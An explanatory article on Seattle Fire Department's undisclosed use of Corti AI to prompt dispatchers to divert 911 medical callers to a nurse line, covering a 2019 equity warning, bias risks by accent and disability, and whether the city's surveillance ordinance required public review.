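# Seattle's Use of AI on 911 Medical Calls and the 2019 Equity Warning

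## How a medical 911 call is handled in Seattle and where the AI comes in

Seattle's Fire Department uses AI software from Corti, a company in Copenhagen, to analyze callers' speech on 911 medical calls. Since December 2023, the software has put messages on dispatchers' screens during calls, suggesting that they transfer some callers to nurses at a call center in Texas rather than send an ambulance at once. The department did not tell callers about the system. The Seattle Times reported on it on June 14, 2026, in Daniel Beekman's *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026). In November 2026, the newspaper added that a city technology officer had warned the Fire Department in 2019 that using AI on medical calls carried equity risks, and had recommended ways to reduce them. Those recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to *Internal report raised concerns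 about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), The Daily Chronicle's reprint of the story.

Whether the officer was right depends a good deal on what the software does with a call, and at what point in it.

### One call, step by step

Medical 911 calls in Seattle go to Fire Department dispatchers, who question the caller and decide what help to send. Corti's *Improving Triage Accuracy in a Top EMS Department*, a case study about its Seattle customer, puts the number of these calls at 149,000 a year, or about one every three and a half minutes.

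The dispatcher works through a script of questions to triage patients, or sort them by how urgently they need care. Seattle used to rely on an off-the-shelf script and, by Corti's account, wanted one it could adapt. Around 2019 the department rebuilt its call-taking with custom Corti software, Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman. Corti also supplies the AI that analyzes speech, which is separate from the call-taking software.

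The dispatcher uses the caller's answers to judge the patient's acuity, meaning how serious and urgent the condition is. If the call needs a crew, the department's computer-aided dispatch system recommends which units to send based on the reported problem and the location, according to *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, an audit for the city (Garcia and Jones, 2022). The department has used that system since 2003, so Seattle's dispatchers had years of practice with a computer's recommendations before Corti arrived. Corti's AI added a recommendation based on the caller's speech.

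The dispatcher then has three options. The first is to send a Fire Department crew. The second is to send an ambulance, usually from the city's contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), for patients who need a ride to hospital but no advanced treatment on the way. The third is to transfer the caller to the nurse line, a Texas call center that AMR runs for people who seem to have minor problems. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance, according to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. Ambulances ordered by the nurses are subject to looser rules than those ordered by the dispatcher. The transfers began in 2022 to relieve a crowded system. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins still defends them on that ground. He told council members that the department has a limited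 number of units and a fast-rising number of calls, as KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reported.

Corti's AI analyzes all of the department's 911 medical calls while the dispatcher is still on the line with the caller. When it classes a call as suited to the nurse line, a live prompt on the dispatcher's screen suggests the transfer. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026), which the city's technology department, Seattle IT, prepared for the City Council, the software processes the first 30 seconds of a call, and the prompt is a "visual cue only". If that figure is right, the suggestion is based on the caller's opening words, and a dispatcher who finishes the questions will usually have more information than the software used.

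Lombard, Scoggins and Corti all say the dispatcher decides whether to transfer a caller. Lombard added that dispatchers who ignore a prompt face no penalty. They can also transfer a caller without a prompt, as they did before December 2023. Still, the officials describe prompts that suggest a transfer, but none that caution against one.

The city's documents are inconsistent about how Corti is used. Seattle IT's April report lists it as in use on 911 calls, but some pages earlier describes it as a Police Department pilot for non-emergency calls. The Urbanist's review of the previous mayor's AI plan listed the Fire Department's test of Corti as a completed pilot, also for non-emergency calls. Neither description matches what the fire chief told the council in September 2026, and the people who run the system are probably the more reliable source. But a council member who read only the first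 half of the April report would have had little reason to think that AI was being used on live medical emergencies.

### From sound to suggestion

Systems of this kind usually work in stages. A speech recognizer turns the sound into text. It is a statistical model trained on many hours of transcribed speech, and it produces the most likely words for each stretch of sound. Small mistakes can greatly change the meaning. For example, it may transcribe "I can't feel my arm" as "I can feel my arm".

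The text goes to a classifier, a program that gives each call a score. Developers train a classifier on past calls labeled by whether the caller's problem was minor. Training adjusts the program's internal weights until the minor calls get high scores and the rest get low ones, and the finished program applies the same weights to new calls. On a scale from 0 to 1, a caller who twisted an ankle yesterday might get 0.94, and a caller with pressure in the chest might get 0.03. Some classifiers also use measurements of the sound itself, such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses.

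Someone then has to choose a threshold, say 0.90, above which the prompt appears. With a lower threshold, the software flags more callers whom a nurse could help, but also more who need an ambulance. Engineering can't settle that choice, which depends on whether the department would rather miss callers a nurse could help or flag callers who need an ambulance.

That description is general, and less is on record about Seattle's version. The data-sharing agreement that the department and Corti signed in 2019, which Beekman quotes, describes an application under development that can "analyze voices, listen for intonation, filter background noises" and that improves by training on real 911 calls. Seven years later, Scoggins told the council committee that a message can pop up based on the caller's words, pace and tone. Both accounts describe software that uses more than a transcript, but neither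 is a technical specification. The agreement predates the live prompts by four years, and Scoggins, the fire chief, was giving a layman's summary in answer to committee questions. So it is likely, but not established, that a caller's manner of speaking affects the score. This would matter because people speak slowly, flatly or loudly for many reasons unrelated to how urgent the emergency is.

Corti has trained the AI it supplies to Seattle on Seattle residents' calls, and it says it is not allowed to use those calls to train models for other customers. The descriptions from Scoggins and Seattle IT are consistent with training the model to match either dispatchers' past transfers or what later turned out to be wrong with the patients. A model trained to match past transfers would reproduce the dispatchers' habits, including the bad ones, while one trained on what was wrong with the patients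 could in principle do better than the dispatchers did.

This evidence gives no good reason to think a chatbot is behind the prompts. The linguist Emily Bender and Decca Muldowney raised the possibility a week after the disclosure in a newsletter, *In Seattle, 911 Uses “AI” to Process Your Calls* (2026), asking in the subtitle whether "the LLM" will decide who needs an ambulance. An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI that runs chatbots. Corti does supply Seattle with a product that contains one, but it is a note-taking app that ambulance crews use after they reach the patient.

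### Three uses of Corti's AI

The Seattle Fire Department has used Corti's AI for three different jobs, which it started years apart. The products are easy to confuse, partly because of how people date them. Corti announced in August 2024 that it had introduced its first AI for emergency medicine with the department in 2019 and that the department still used Corti to triage 911 calls. Seattle IT also dates the system to 2019. By Lombard's account, AI had not been steering live calls for all that time, although these statements could give that impression.

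The oldest use of the AI is quality control. After a call ends, the software checks whether the dispatcher asked the right questions. Lombard said employees can review only a small percentage of the department's medical calls, and the AI can check many more. In *Webinar*, Cullen presented this use on Corti's behalf alongside a speaker from Seattle Medic One, the department's emergency medical service. According to Corti, Boston's emergency medical service has used the company's AI the same way. If the software gets a caller's words wrong at this stage, the dispatcher's review will contain an error, but the department will already have decided what help to send.

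Live prompts are the second job, and here a mistake can reach the patient. The department began them in December 2023, only for the nurse line, and Lombard gave consistency as the reason: different dispatchers should pick out the same sorts of calls for transfer. Of the three uses this is the only one that can change what help a caller gets while the caller is still waiting for it. The 2019 warning came when the AI was, by the department's account, confined to finished calls and research, so its author was writing about a risk that lay mostly ahead. (The research is slightly older than the agreement. Corti dates its partnership with Medic One to 2018, and its early tests in Seattle concerned the detection of cardiac arrest.)

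The newest AI tool is Corti Assistant, a note-taking app. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) sets out a pilot of at least six months, starting in August 2026. The app runs on a phone or tablet and transcribes the conversation between the patient and the emergency medical technician or paramedic. After the crew member corrects the transcript, a language model picks out medical facts such as blood pressure, medicines and the main complaint. The crew member checks these facts and pastes them by hand into the patient's record. If the app's output and the handwritten notes disagree, the handwritten notes take precedence.

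Crews are supposed to tell patients about the app before starting it, and patients can refuse its use. Corti does not train its models on the data the app collects. The department takes less care with 911 callers, who are not told about the AI and cannot decline it, and whose calls may be used for training. This is odd, because the app helps with paperwork while the prompt can affect whether an ambulance comes.

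### Counting errors, and asking who bears them

A live prompt can be wrong in two ways, which are usually described with terms from medical testing. Here, a "case" is a caller whose problem is minor enough for the nurse line. Sensitivity is the share of cases that a person or system correctly flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that they correctly do not flag. A false positive is a non-case that the system flags, which here means a prompt to transfer someone who needs an ambulance at once. The numbers below are invented.

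| 1,000 imaginary calls | Prompt appears | No prompt | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor problem, nurse line suitable | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Needs an ambulance at once | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 150 out of 200, or 75%, and specificity is 760 out of 800, or 95%. But 40 of the 190 prompts, about one in five, are false positives. Callers who need an ambulance outnumber those with minor problems four to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many errors. With a stricter threshold, the software might flag 100 of the minor calls and 8 of the serious ones. Specificity would rise to 99% and only about one prompt in 14 would be wrong, but half of the suitable callers would go unflagged.

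A false positive does harm only if the dispatcher follows it and transfers a caller who needed an ambulance at once to the nurse line (a wrong diversion). If dispatchers in the example overrule 30 of the 40 bad prompts, 10 wrong diversions remain. The number of wrong diversions, which is the figure that matters for patients, therefore depends on the dispatchers' decisions as well as the software's accuracy.

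On the nurse-line task, a false positive from Corti's AI means that a patient gets less urgent help than they need. False positives are therefore riskier here than in cardiac arrest detection, the task Corti became known for, where they lead to more urgent help than the patient needs.

Equity here concerns whether the system serves some groups of callers worse than others. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) summarizes the 2019 concern as bias based on accents, disabilities and race. An average can hide such a gap. Suppose that 100 of the 800 imaginary callers who need an ambulance speak with an accent that the software handles badly. If 12 of those 100 get a false prompt, and 28 of the other 700 do, the total is still 40 and the overall specificity is still 95%. But the rate of false prompts is 12% in the small group and 4% in the large one. Detecting this difference requires counting errors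 separately for each group.

Bender and Muldowney explain why such a gap is reasonable to expect from speech technology. Automatic speech processing does not work equally well for everyone, and nobody can be sure it works for the people who may call unless someone has evaluated it on their accents, ages and disabilities. They add that such systems tend to do best with calm speakers, which 911 callers often are not. They see one advantage in the Seattle arrangement, which is that it leaves the street address, a type of word that automatic transcription often gets wrong, to the dispatcher.

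Their argument gives reason to suspect a problem in Seattle but doesn't show that one exists. It also leaves out the dispatcher, who may struggle with an unfamiliar accent too. A prompt could make that worse by reinforcing a misunderstanding, or could sometimes help by applying the same standard to a caller whom a tired dispatcher would have dismissed. A fair comparison would count the wrong diversions made by dispatchers with and without prompts, for each group of callers.

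### Timeline

- 2019: The Fire Department and Corti sign a data-sharing agreement, and around that time the department starts to run Corti's AI on completed calls. A city technology officer warns the department about equity risks.
- 2022: Dispatchers begin to transfer some callers to AMR's nurse line.
- December 2023: Live prompts begin.
- August 21, 2024: Corti states in a press release that Seattle uses its product to triage 911 calls.
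- April 1, 2026: Seattle IT lists Corti in its report to the City Council.
- Late May 2026: The Fire Department confirms to The Seattle Times that it has used the AI without disclosure to callers or public review.
- June 14, 2026: The Seattle Times publishes its account of the system.
- August 2026: The pilot of the note-taking app begins.
- September 2026: The City Council's public safety committee questions fire officials, who say that the University of Washington is evaluating the prompts.
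- November 2026: The Seattle Times reports the 2019 warning, and experts call on the city to suspend the AI until it has completed a public evaluation.

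## What the 2019 warning said and what the Fire Department did with it

In a 2019 memo, a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the Fire Department that experimenting with AI on 911 medical calls would pose equity risks, according to Beekman's November 2026 story, which The Daily Chronicle reprinted. She knew of research showing that AI could preserve or worsen bias based on traits such as race and gender, and she worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. FireRescue1's summary of the memo also lists accents and disabilities.

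These traits can cause problems at different points in the software. An accent, or a disability that affects speech, can lead the speech recognizer to produce the wrong words. Race and gender can matter even when the transcript is perfect. For example, if dispatchers used to take women's reports of pain less seriously than men's, a classifier trained to match their decisions could reproduce that bias, since a caller's words or pitch often reveal the patient's sex. A better speech recognizer would therefore address only some of her concerns.

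The concern was already known in 2019. Emily Bender has worked on the social effects of language technology since late 2016. According to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter she writes with Decca Muldowney, automatic transcription in emergency services has been her "nightmare example" since early in that work. Bender lives in Seattle, so the department could have consulted a local specialist.

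Beekman writes that the officer "recommended" ways to reduce the risks. The word suggests that the department did not have to adopt them.

### The advice to tell the public

Among other things, she recommended that the department plan to share details with the public. Even a page on the department's website explaining what the software did with calls and what the department knew about the software's errors would have done much to meet this recommendation.

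When Beekman asked about the system in 2026, the department's website had no such page, nor any other notice about AI on medical calls. After two months of questions from the newspaper, officials confirmed that they had been using the software without telling callers. Assistant Chief Lombard then said the department would be open about its use of AI from then on. This is strong evidence that the department had not followed the recommendation by December 2023, when the live prompts began, or in the two years after. It may have drawn up a plan in 2019 and dropped it before telling callers anything.

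Still, the department spoke openly about its work with Corti. Its lead dispatcher, Hilton Almond, praised the collaboration in Corti's 2024 promotional video. In 2025 the department gave tours and demonstrations to visitors from the Coast Guard, Dallas, Alaska and Taiwan, and mentioned them in its annual report. Its medical director, Michael Sayre, discussed the prompts at a symposium. A resident who followed the trade closely could have learned a fair amount. The department didn't tell callers about Corti, but it probably wasn't trying to hide it. It seems more likely that officials thought of Corti as something to discuss with other professionals, and that nobody had the job of explaining it to callers.

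The note-taking app that the department began to pilot in August 2026 went through a different process. Lombard had told Beekman in June that the department was "running it through the whole city process", which produced a written assessment for publication. In it, the Seattle Fire Department names the product, describes what happens to a patient's data, and gives crews a sentence to read to patients before starting the app. A similar document about the 911 software would have satisfied much of the officer's advice on public information.

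It would not have satisfied all of her concerns, judging by how the department filled in the form. An officer worried about accents and disabilities would probably have sent several of the answers back. One question asks whose data the app will process, including any sub-populations, and offers children, older adults and unhoused people as examples. The department answered that the data subjects are all members of the public who call for emergency services. Another question asks for metrics, and the department named none in its answer, although it says elsewhere that it will review the app's accuracy. The sentence for patients calls the app "a transcription technology" and doesn't mention that a language model will process the transcript.

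### Testing for bias

The usual precaution against bias is to test the software separately on the groups it might fail. There is little sign that the department did this before it turned on the prompts. Lombard said in 2026 that it had no metrics to share with the public on whether the AI improved outcomes for 911 callers. A department without such figures for all callers probably doesn't have them for callers with accents or speech impairments. Corti may have run its own tests, and the department may have seen the results. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Beekman that research had revealed the potential for biased treatment by race, gender and socioeconomic class, and added, "I have no idea how they've taken that into account."

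Some of what the officer was asking for has since become general city policy, which suggests the requests were reasonable. The Urbanist reported that a policy the previous mayor's administration released with its AI plan requires employees to complete a racial equity toolkit, a set of questions about how a decision will affect different racial groups, before they use AI in a new way. In its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program*, the City of Seattle acknowledges that AI systems can "perpetuate inequity and bias" and commits to evaluating them through an equity lens and making documentation about them public. The prompts were already in use when the toolkit rule came in, though, and a rule about new uses is easy to overlook for a system that dispatchers work with every day.

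### Whether the department "ignored" the warning

News coverage on November 5, 2026 differed on what had happened to the memo. FireRescue1's headline begins "Tech officer: Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings", which would normally mean that the officer said this. The Daily Chronicle's headline also uses "ignored", but does not attribute it to anyone. FireRescue1's own summary uses the milder "unaddressed". The most careful wording is in the opening of the story, where Beekman writes that the recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". That is the reporter's judgment, and he does not attribute it to the officer there.

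Outlets that reprint a story often write their own headlines, so an editor may have chosen "ignored" to shorten Beekman's sentence. The officer may also have used the word or agreed with it. Either way, the headline is weak evidence of what happened inside the department in 2019.

Beekman's opening describes advice that led to very little, and "almost" leaves open the possibility that the department took some small step. "Ignored" would imply that somebody at the department read the advice and decided to do nothing about it. An outright refusal would be worse in one respect, since officials would have considered the risk to callers and accepted it, but a refusal usually comes with a reason that other people can examine.

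The memo could have gone missing. By 2026, fire officials could not explain their current contracts with Corti to Beekman or give him a detailed accounting of what they paid the company, which comes to about $260,000 a year. Officials who have trouble describing a current contract could easily have lost track of a memo from before the pandemic. But the officer addressed her warning to the Fire Department, and it must have survived somewhere in the city's files for Beekman to report on it.

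Neglect is the explanation that fits best. It accounts for the department's inaction both in the weeks after the memo arrived and in the years that followed, without assuming that anyone acted in bad faith. The department had an obvious occasion to revisit the risks in 2023, when it moved the AI from finished calls to live ones. It also had some recent experience with outside scrutiny, because Garcia and Jones had audited its dispatch software for the city only fifteen months earlier. Even an official who had never heard of the memo could have asked then whether the software could correctly interpret everyone who calls 911. It is therefore fair to say that the warning went unaddressed, but the evidence doesn't fully support saying that the department ignored it.

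### The agreement with Corti

In the same year as the warning, the department signed its agreement to share recordings of real emergency calls with Corti, which wanted them as training material. According to the passage Beekman quotes, the application "trains itself by listening to actual calls", and access to 911 calls was "critical" for building its knowledge base.

Developers guide the software's training by choosing the recordings, labeling them and deciding what counts as an error. More recordings usually improve the program, and recordings from Seattle should make it better at handling Seattle's callers, including some with accents that are rare in Denmark.

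Training reduces the program's total error, and a small group contributes little to that total. Suppose that one caller in 200 has a particular speech impairment. About 745 of Seattle's 149,000 medical calls a year would come from this group. If one in 100 of those concerned a cardiac arrest, a year's calls would give the developers about seven examples, and the program could fail on all seven without much effect on its overall score. These proportions are invented, but the problem is real for any small group and any rare emergency. More calls alone will not solve it, but developers can reduce it by collecting extra recordings from the group or giving its calls more weight, and they can detect it by reporting the group's results separately.

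The quoted passage covers what the software would do and why the company needed the calls, and includes nothing of this kind. The limits Corti says apply to its use of Seattle's calls, and Lombard's assurance that patients' confidential information is not at risk, concern ownership and privacy. Those are real concerns but different ones, because a program can misunderstand people who stammer even if the company keeps every recording confidential.

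If the officer wrote her memo before the department signed the agreement, the agreement was the obvious place to act on her advice. The city had something Corti badly wanted and could have asked for error rates by group in return. If she wrote it afterward, the department still had four years to ask for those rates before it let the software influence live calls.

### From cardiac arrest to minor complaints

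Corti's early work in Seattle tested whether its AI could detect cardiac arrest. The software that went live in 2023 is used to find callers whose problems are minor enough for the nurse line. Most of the officer's warnings also apply to this later system, and some apply more strongly, although a defender of the department could reasonably say that she had warned about a different one.

One reason is that people with milder complaints can often call for themselves. When they do, the software has to work with their voice, even if their speech is slurred from an old stroke or they speak through a device. Someone in cardiac arrest is unconscious, so a relative or bystander speaks instead. That person's accent could confuse the software, but the patient's speech doesn't affect it. So the concern about disability was fairly narrow in the cardiac arrest test but is central to the nurse line.

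Unequal performance also has different consequences on the nurse line. If the cardiac arrest software caught 90 of every 100 arrests when callers had a common local accent, but only 75 when they had a less familiar one, the second group would unfairly get less benefit. Yet when the software misses an arrest, the dispatcher is in roughly the same position as without it, provided they have not come to rely on its alerts. On the nurse line, the difference that matters is in how often each group's calls produce false prompts. A group with more of them runs a higher risk that a dispatcher will steer a seriously ill patient away from an ambulance, and these callers could be worse off than if Seattle had never bought the software.

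So a good result on the old task would not have justified using the software for the new one. The department would have had to test separately for wrong diversions. In one way this is easier than the test the officer might have wanted in 2019, because calls suitable for a nurse are much more common than cardiac arrests. The software has also been running on live calls for almost three years, which at Seattle's volume means more than 400,000 calls. The recordings would not be labeled by accent or disability, so people would have to listen to a sample and label it, which is tedious but well within the means of a university research group.

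The officer's remark about life-or-death decisions needs the most adjustment. The prompts are meant for low-level problems, and the stakes may well be modest for most callers who get one, but they are high for a caller whose problem only sounds minor. Beekman reported that Fire Chief Scoggins, discussing nurse-ordered ambulances, told the City Council in September 2026 that calls classed as lower-level emergencies "are now out of our system". The department would therefore find it hard to notice that a serious problem had been mistaken for a minor one. The stakes may also rise, because Sayre said at the 2025 symposium that the next step was to turn the AI on "for higher-acuity calls, as well". If the department does that, it will be using the software for the kind of decision the officer had in mind.

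Her advice about informing the public still applies in full. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that people call 911 because they have to, so they cannot avoid the AI. He also argued that someone wrongly routed out of the 911 system "has a right to know how it happened". At present, such a person would have little reason to ask whether software was involved.

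### The replies and the call for suspension

In June and September 2026, before the story about the memo appeared, the department and Corti defended the system mainly by saying that dispatchers make the decisions. The department called its approach to AI on live calls conservative, and a Corti spokesperson wrote that the company's role was to support dispatchers' work, "not replace or override clinical judgment". Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed this at the September hearing.

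Leaving the decision to a dispatcher is a real safeguard, but the officer worried that bias could affect that decision. A dispatcher can correct a biased prompt only if they notice that something is wrong with it, which is least likely when they are also struggling to understand the caller. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a nonprofit, told Beekman that a person should always have the final say, and warned that incentives to agree with the AI could weaken this safeguard. Neither the department nor Corti explained in either of Beekman's reports from those months how they had checked for differences between groups.

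City Hall's answers were more general. Mayor Katie Wilson had written in May that the city's use of AI required "a careful analysis of privacy and bias", and her spokesperson said in June that the administration would develop a framework for reassessing uses of AI that the city had already authorized. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, declined to comment until he had done "some due diligence". After holding the September hearing, he told Beekman that "the main to-do item" was better oversight of the ambulances that nurses order.

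In November, experts called for the department to suspend its use of the AI until a public evaluation is complete, according to FireRescue1. Most of the specialists in Beekman's June story had not gone that far. Roesner had thought it unclear whether the system was good or bad. Jevan Hutson, who directs a technology law clinic at the University of Washington, was not categorically against AI on 911 calls, but said "the governance is not matching the stakes".

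The case for a suspension is fairly strong, mainly because it would disrupt so little. Dispatchers transferred callers to the nurse line without prompts from 2022 until December 2023, and they could do so again. The software could keep scoring calls with its messages switched off, so that evaluators could compare its suggestions with what dispatchers did and what was actually wrong with the patients. The best argument against a suspension is that the prompts may be helping. If they are, suspending them would send some ambulances to people whom a nurse could have helped, in a system that is already short of units. The department would need outcome figures to support this argument, and it has not produced them.

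Fire officials told the council in September that the University of Washington is evaluating the program's effectiveness, but they did not immediately give details. The evaluation could report only overall figures, such as how many more callers reach the nurse line, and the university could share it only with the department. To address the officer's concerns, the evaluation would have to be public and count wrong diversions separately for each group she named.

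## Whether city rules required a public review

Seattle's surveillance ordinance probably required the Fire Department to submit the live prompts for public review and a City Council vote before dispatchers used them, but the department did neither. The city could still argue otherwise, because nobody has tested whether the ordinance covers this kind of software, and the city has read it more narrowly since 2024.

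Seattle City Council's *An Ordinance relating to The City of Seattle's acquisition and use* (2017) replaced an older chapter of the city code in August 2017 and is the present law. A department that wants a surveillance technology must first write a public report on it and get the council's approval. It may then use the technology only in the ways the report sets out. Corti came to Seattle after this law, so the department could not have regarded it as old equipment, and old equipment had to go through the process anyway. In 2019, the city wrote a report on the department's dispatch software, which had been running since 2003.

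Garcia and Jones trace the ordinance to worries about privacy, the lack of any process for acquiring such technologies, and the over-surveillance of particular groups. Those worries apply more to street cameras than to Corti. People who call 911 want the city to listen, and the danger is that it will misunderstand them. This is a fair argument for keeping triage software out of a surveillance law, but the council adopted a definition broader than the worries behind it.

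### The definition, part by part

The City of Seattle's *Q2 2025 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025) contains the test that city staff use. A technology counts as surveillance if its "primary purpose" is to watch or analyze how identifiable people move, behave or act, and if it does this in a way that is reasonably likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, free speech or association, racial equity or social justice.

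The "observe or analyze" part is the easiest to establish. Corti's AI analyzes every medical call, and both the 2019 data-sharing agreement and the fire chief describe it that way.

The words "behavior, or actions" are nearly as easy to apply. Chief Scoggins told the council that a prompt can depend on a caller's pace and tone, as Beekman reported, and how a person speaks is behavior in the ordinary sense of the word. If the software used only a transcript, the city could say that it analyzed information rather than behavior.

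The individuals also have to be identifiable, but the software itself doesn't have to identify them. According to Garcia and Jones, the department's dispatch system holds callers' names, phone numbers, addresses and medical conditions. Anyone with access to that system and to Corti's results could probably use the time of a call to match a prompt to a person.

The part about concerns sets a low bar, since it requires only that concerns be likely, not proof of harm. The 2019 warning, written by someone who worked for the city, had already raised a concern about racial equity.

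The department's strongest argument rests on the remaining term, "primary purpose". It could argue that the prompts are meant to get callers the right kind of help, and that analyzing their speech is only a means to that end. But almost any surveillance technology has some further purpose. Police use license plate readers to find stolen cars, and few people would say that this exempts the readers from a surveillance law. It makes more sense to ask what the technology itself does, and Corti's AI does little with a call except analyze it. The dispatch software is a harder case because it mainly recommends which fire engines and ambulances to send, but the city treated it as a surveillance technology for years.

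### Consent and the other exemptions

The ordinance exempts information that people knowingly and voluntarily consent to provide, for example to receive a city service. An ambulance is a city service, so the exemption at first appears to cover a large share of 911 calls.

Garcia and Jones considered the same point for the dispatch software in 2022, after officials questioned whether most of its data belonged under the ordinance. They concluded that the exemption would cover what callers disclose about themselves but not what they disclose about someone else, because that person did not provide it. Relatives and bystanders make many medical calls. The auditors thought sorting the data by who supplied it might not be feasible.

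They also concluded that the exemption should not cover the notes that fire officials add to the system without a person's consent or knowledge. A Corti result is a similar record. Callers who describe their chest pain have agreed to tell a dispatcher about it, but they have not knowingly agreed to let a company's software judge the speed and tone of their voice, because nobody told them that it would.

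The Seattle City Council included several other exemptions. One is for information from people who had a clear opportunity to opt out, which Seattle's 911 callers did not have. Others cover police body cameras and various fixed cameras. The only one that comes close to covering Corti is for technology that monitors only city employees at work. The department could have cited it in 2019, when the AI was checking whether dispatchers had asked the right questions, but the software was also processing the callers' half of the conversation, so the claim that it monitored only employees would have been weak. The exemption does not cover the live prompts, which are about the caller.

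### The argument about stored audio

According to The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*, a Fire Department spokesperson gave the technology news site GeekWire two reasons why Corti's software doesn't count as surveillance: it keeps no audio from the calls, and it doesn't work out who is calling.

The source of this statement is unclear. Neither Beekman's original Seattle Times investigation nor GeekWire's short summary, which credits the newspaper for its findings, contains it. The Next Web also makes mistakes elsewhere. It credits GeekWire with an interview with Ryan Calo, though GeekWire quotes him as speaking to the Times, and it presents his remark about wrongly routed callers as a reply to the department's legal position. It says the AI was in use for 18 months, but December 2023 to June 2026 is 30 months. It also quotes the ordinance in words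 that differ from the city's own test. A spokesperson may well have made the argument, but the statement can't be traced beyond The Next Web, and it would be unfair to treat it as the department's settled position.

A city lawyer might still make this argument. Its first half is irrelevant because storage is not part of the test. A guard who watches a live camera feed is observing people even if the camera records nothing. The second half confuses identifying people with being able to identify them.

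It is also hard to reconcile with Corti's acknowledgment that the company has used residents' calls to train the AI it supplies to Seattle. Developers normally go through their training examples many times and set some aside for testing, so somebody has to keep the recordings, or transcripts or measurements made from them. The quality checks on finished calls need a recording too. To teach the software which callers had turned out to be seriously ill, the developers would also have to match calls with patients.

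The statement could be true if the part of the software that produces the prompts discards the audio immediately after processing it, and the training recordings come from the city's own archive. The statement would then describe only that component and leave out how the developers built it.

Jevan Hutson, the privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman, "I don't know how you escape a surveillance review." He accepted that the city has long recorded 911 calls and that the calls are partly public, but he thought AI complicated the matter. He did not give a full legal argument in the story. The wording of the test supports his view, though there is some doubt about the "primary purpose" requirement.

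### What a review would have involved

The Fire Department knew the process, because it had been through it with its dispatch software.

The first step is a surveillance impact report, in which the department describes the technology, its total cost, the data it collects, who receives the data and how long the department keeps it. The department must also give evidence of the technology's benefits. The links to this evidence were broken in the dispatch software's report, and the department had to supply new ones when Garcia and Jones asked.

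The report includes answers to the city's Racial Equity Toolkit, which includes questions about the risk of racial or ethnic bias in each use of the technology, the department's efforts to reduce that risk, and possible unintended consequences. For Corti, a candid answer would have required the department to give error rates for different groups of callers or admit that it didn't have them. The 2019 warning raised essentially the same issue, and the department would have had to address it in a public document.

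Residents then comment. Garcia and Jones counted 22 concerns and issues from the public in the dispatch software's report. A working group of community members writes its own assessment of the effects on privacy and civil liberties, and all of this material goes to the City Council. The council approved the dispatch software in March 2021 and added a request for equity metrics, which would show whether the system affected some groups differently.

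After approval, the City Auditor checks each year whether the department complies with the terms. In the 2022 audit, Garcia and Jones found that the department generally complied, but they made 19 recommendations. The department had kept all its dispatch data since 2003, contrary to state and local rules on how long to keep records. It had no data-sharing agreements with the outside organizations that received the data. It dealt with 18 of the 22 public concerns during the audit, which suggests that the audit prompted it to act.

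The department's record on equity was worse. Eighteen months after the council's vote, it had not begun the analysis needed for the metrics the council had requested. The auditors asked it to report the results by the end of 2022. A surveillance review of Corti could easily have ended the same way, with the department promising to study bias and then not doing it. But the promise would have been public and an auditor would have asked about it every year, whereas nobody outside the department was in a position to follow up on the 2019 warning.

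Timing would not have been much of an obstacle to a review. The dispatch software took about two years to get from its 2019 report to the council's vote. At that pace, a review of Corti that began when the department signed the data-sharing agreement would have finished well before December 2023. If the council had approved Corti only for checking finished calls, the department would have needed to return for approval before using it on live ones, because approval covers only the uses in the report.

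### How the city's reading changed in 2024

*2023 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Stepper, Alderson and Jones, 2024) reports that Seattle IT decided on September 16, 2024, that the dispatch software was not a surveillance technology after all. This ended the software's annual audits. Garcia and Jones had recommended in 2022 that the city decide whether to exempt any of the software's data, but the city went further and removed the whole system from its list of surveillance technologies.

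This decision is the department's best precedent. If the ordinance does not cover dispatch software that stores callers' names, addresses and illnesses, an official could reasonably conclude that it does not cover a program that suggests referring a caller to a nurse. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the dispatch software works from what the dispatcher enters, while Corti's AI analyzes the caller's speech. Still, officials who had just removed the dispatch software from the ordinance's coverage would probably not have been eager to add Corti's AI.

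However, the decision came nine months after the live prompts began, so it cannot explain what the department did. At the time, the city was still treating the dispatch software as a surveillance technology, along with the Fire Department's emergency scene cameras and the binoculars that Seattle City Light, the electric utility, uses to look for diverted power. Seattle IT took all of these off the list on the same day. If the city read its rules broadly enough to include binoculars, it is hard to see how they could have left out software that listens to every medical call.

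At the least, the city should have tested whether Corti met the ordinance's definition of surveillance and published the answer. It routinely does this for products that hardly anybody would call surveillance. In 2025, for example, it concluded that Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, did not meet the definition. Beekman reported that the city had not assessed the Fire Department's AI under the ordinance. If the city had included a short entry for Corti in a quarterly report, even one concluding that it did not meet the definition, residents would have known that the software existed and critics could have disputed the city's reasoning.

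Under another city rule, the chief technology officer will inform the council if staff discover that a department acquired technology outside the process, according to the City of Seattle's *Q2 2026 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026). That report covers April to June 2026, the quarter in which the Fire Department confirmed to The Seattle Times that the prompts had never had a public review.

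### How the public found out

Most residents had their first real chance to learn about the prompts on Sunday, June 14, 2026, when The Seattle Times published Beekman's investigation. The trade site EMS1 reprinted it the next day under the headline *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (Beekman, 2026). GeekWire and The Next Web followed, the latter with the words "Nobody was told" in its headline.

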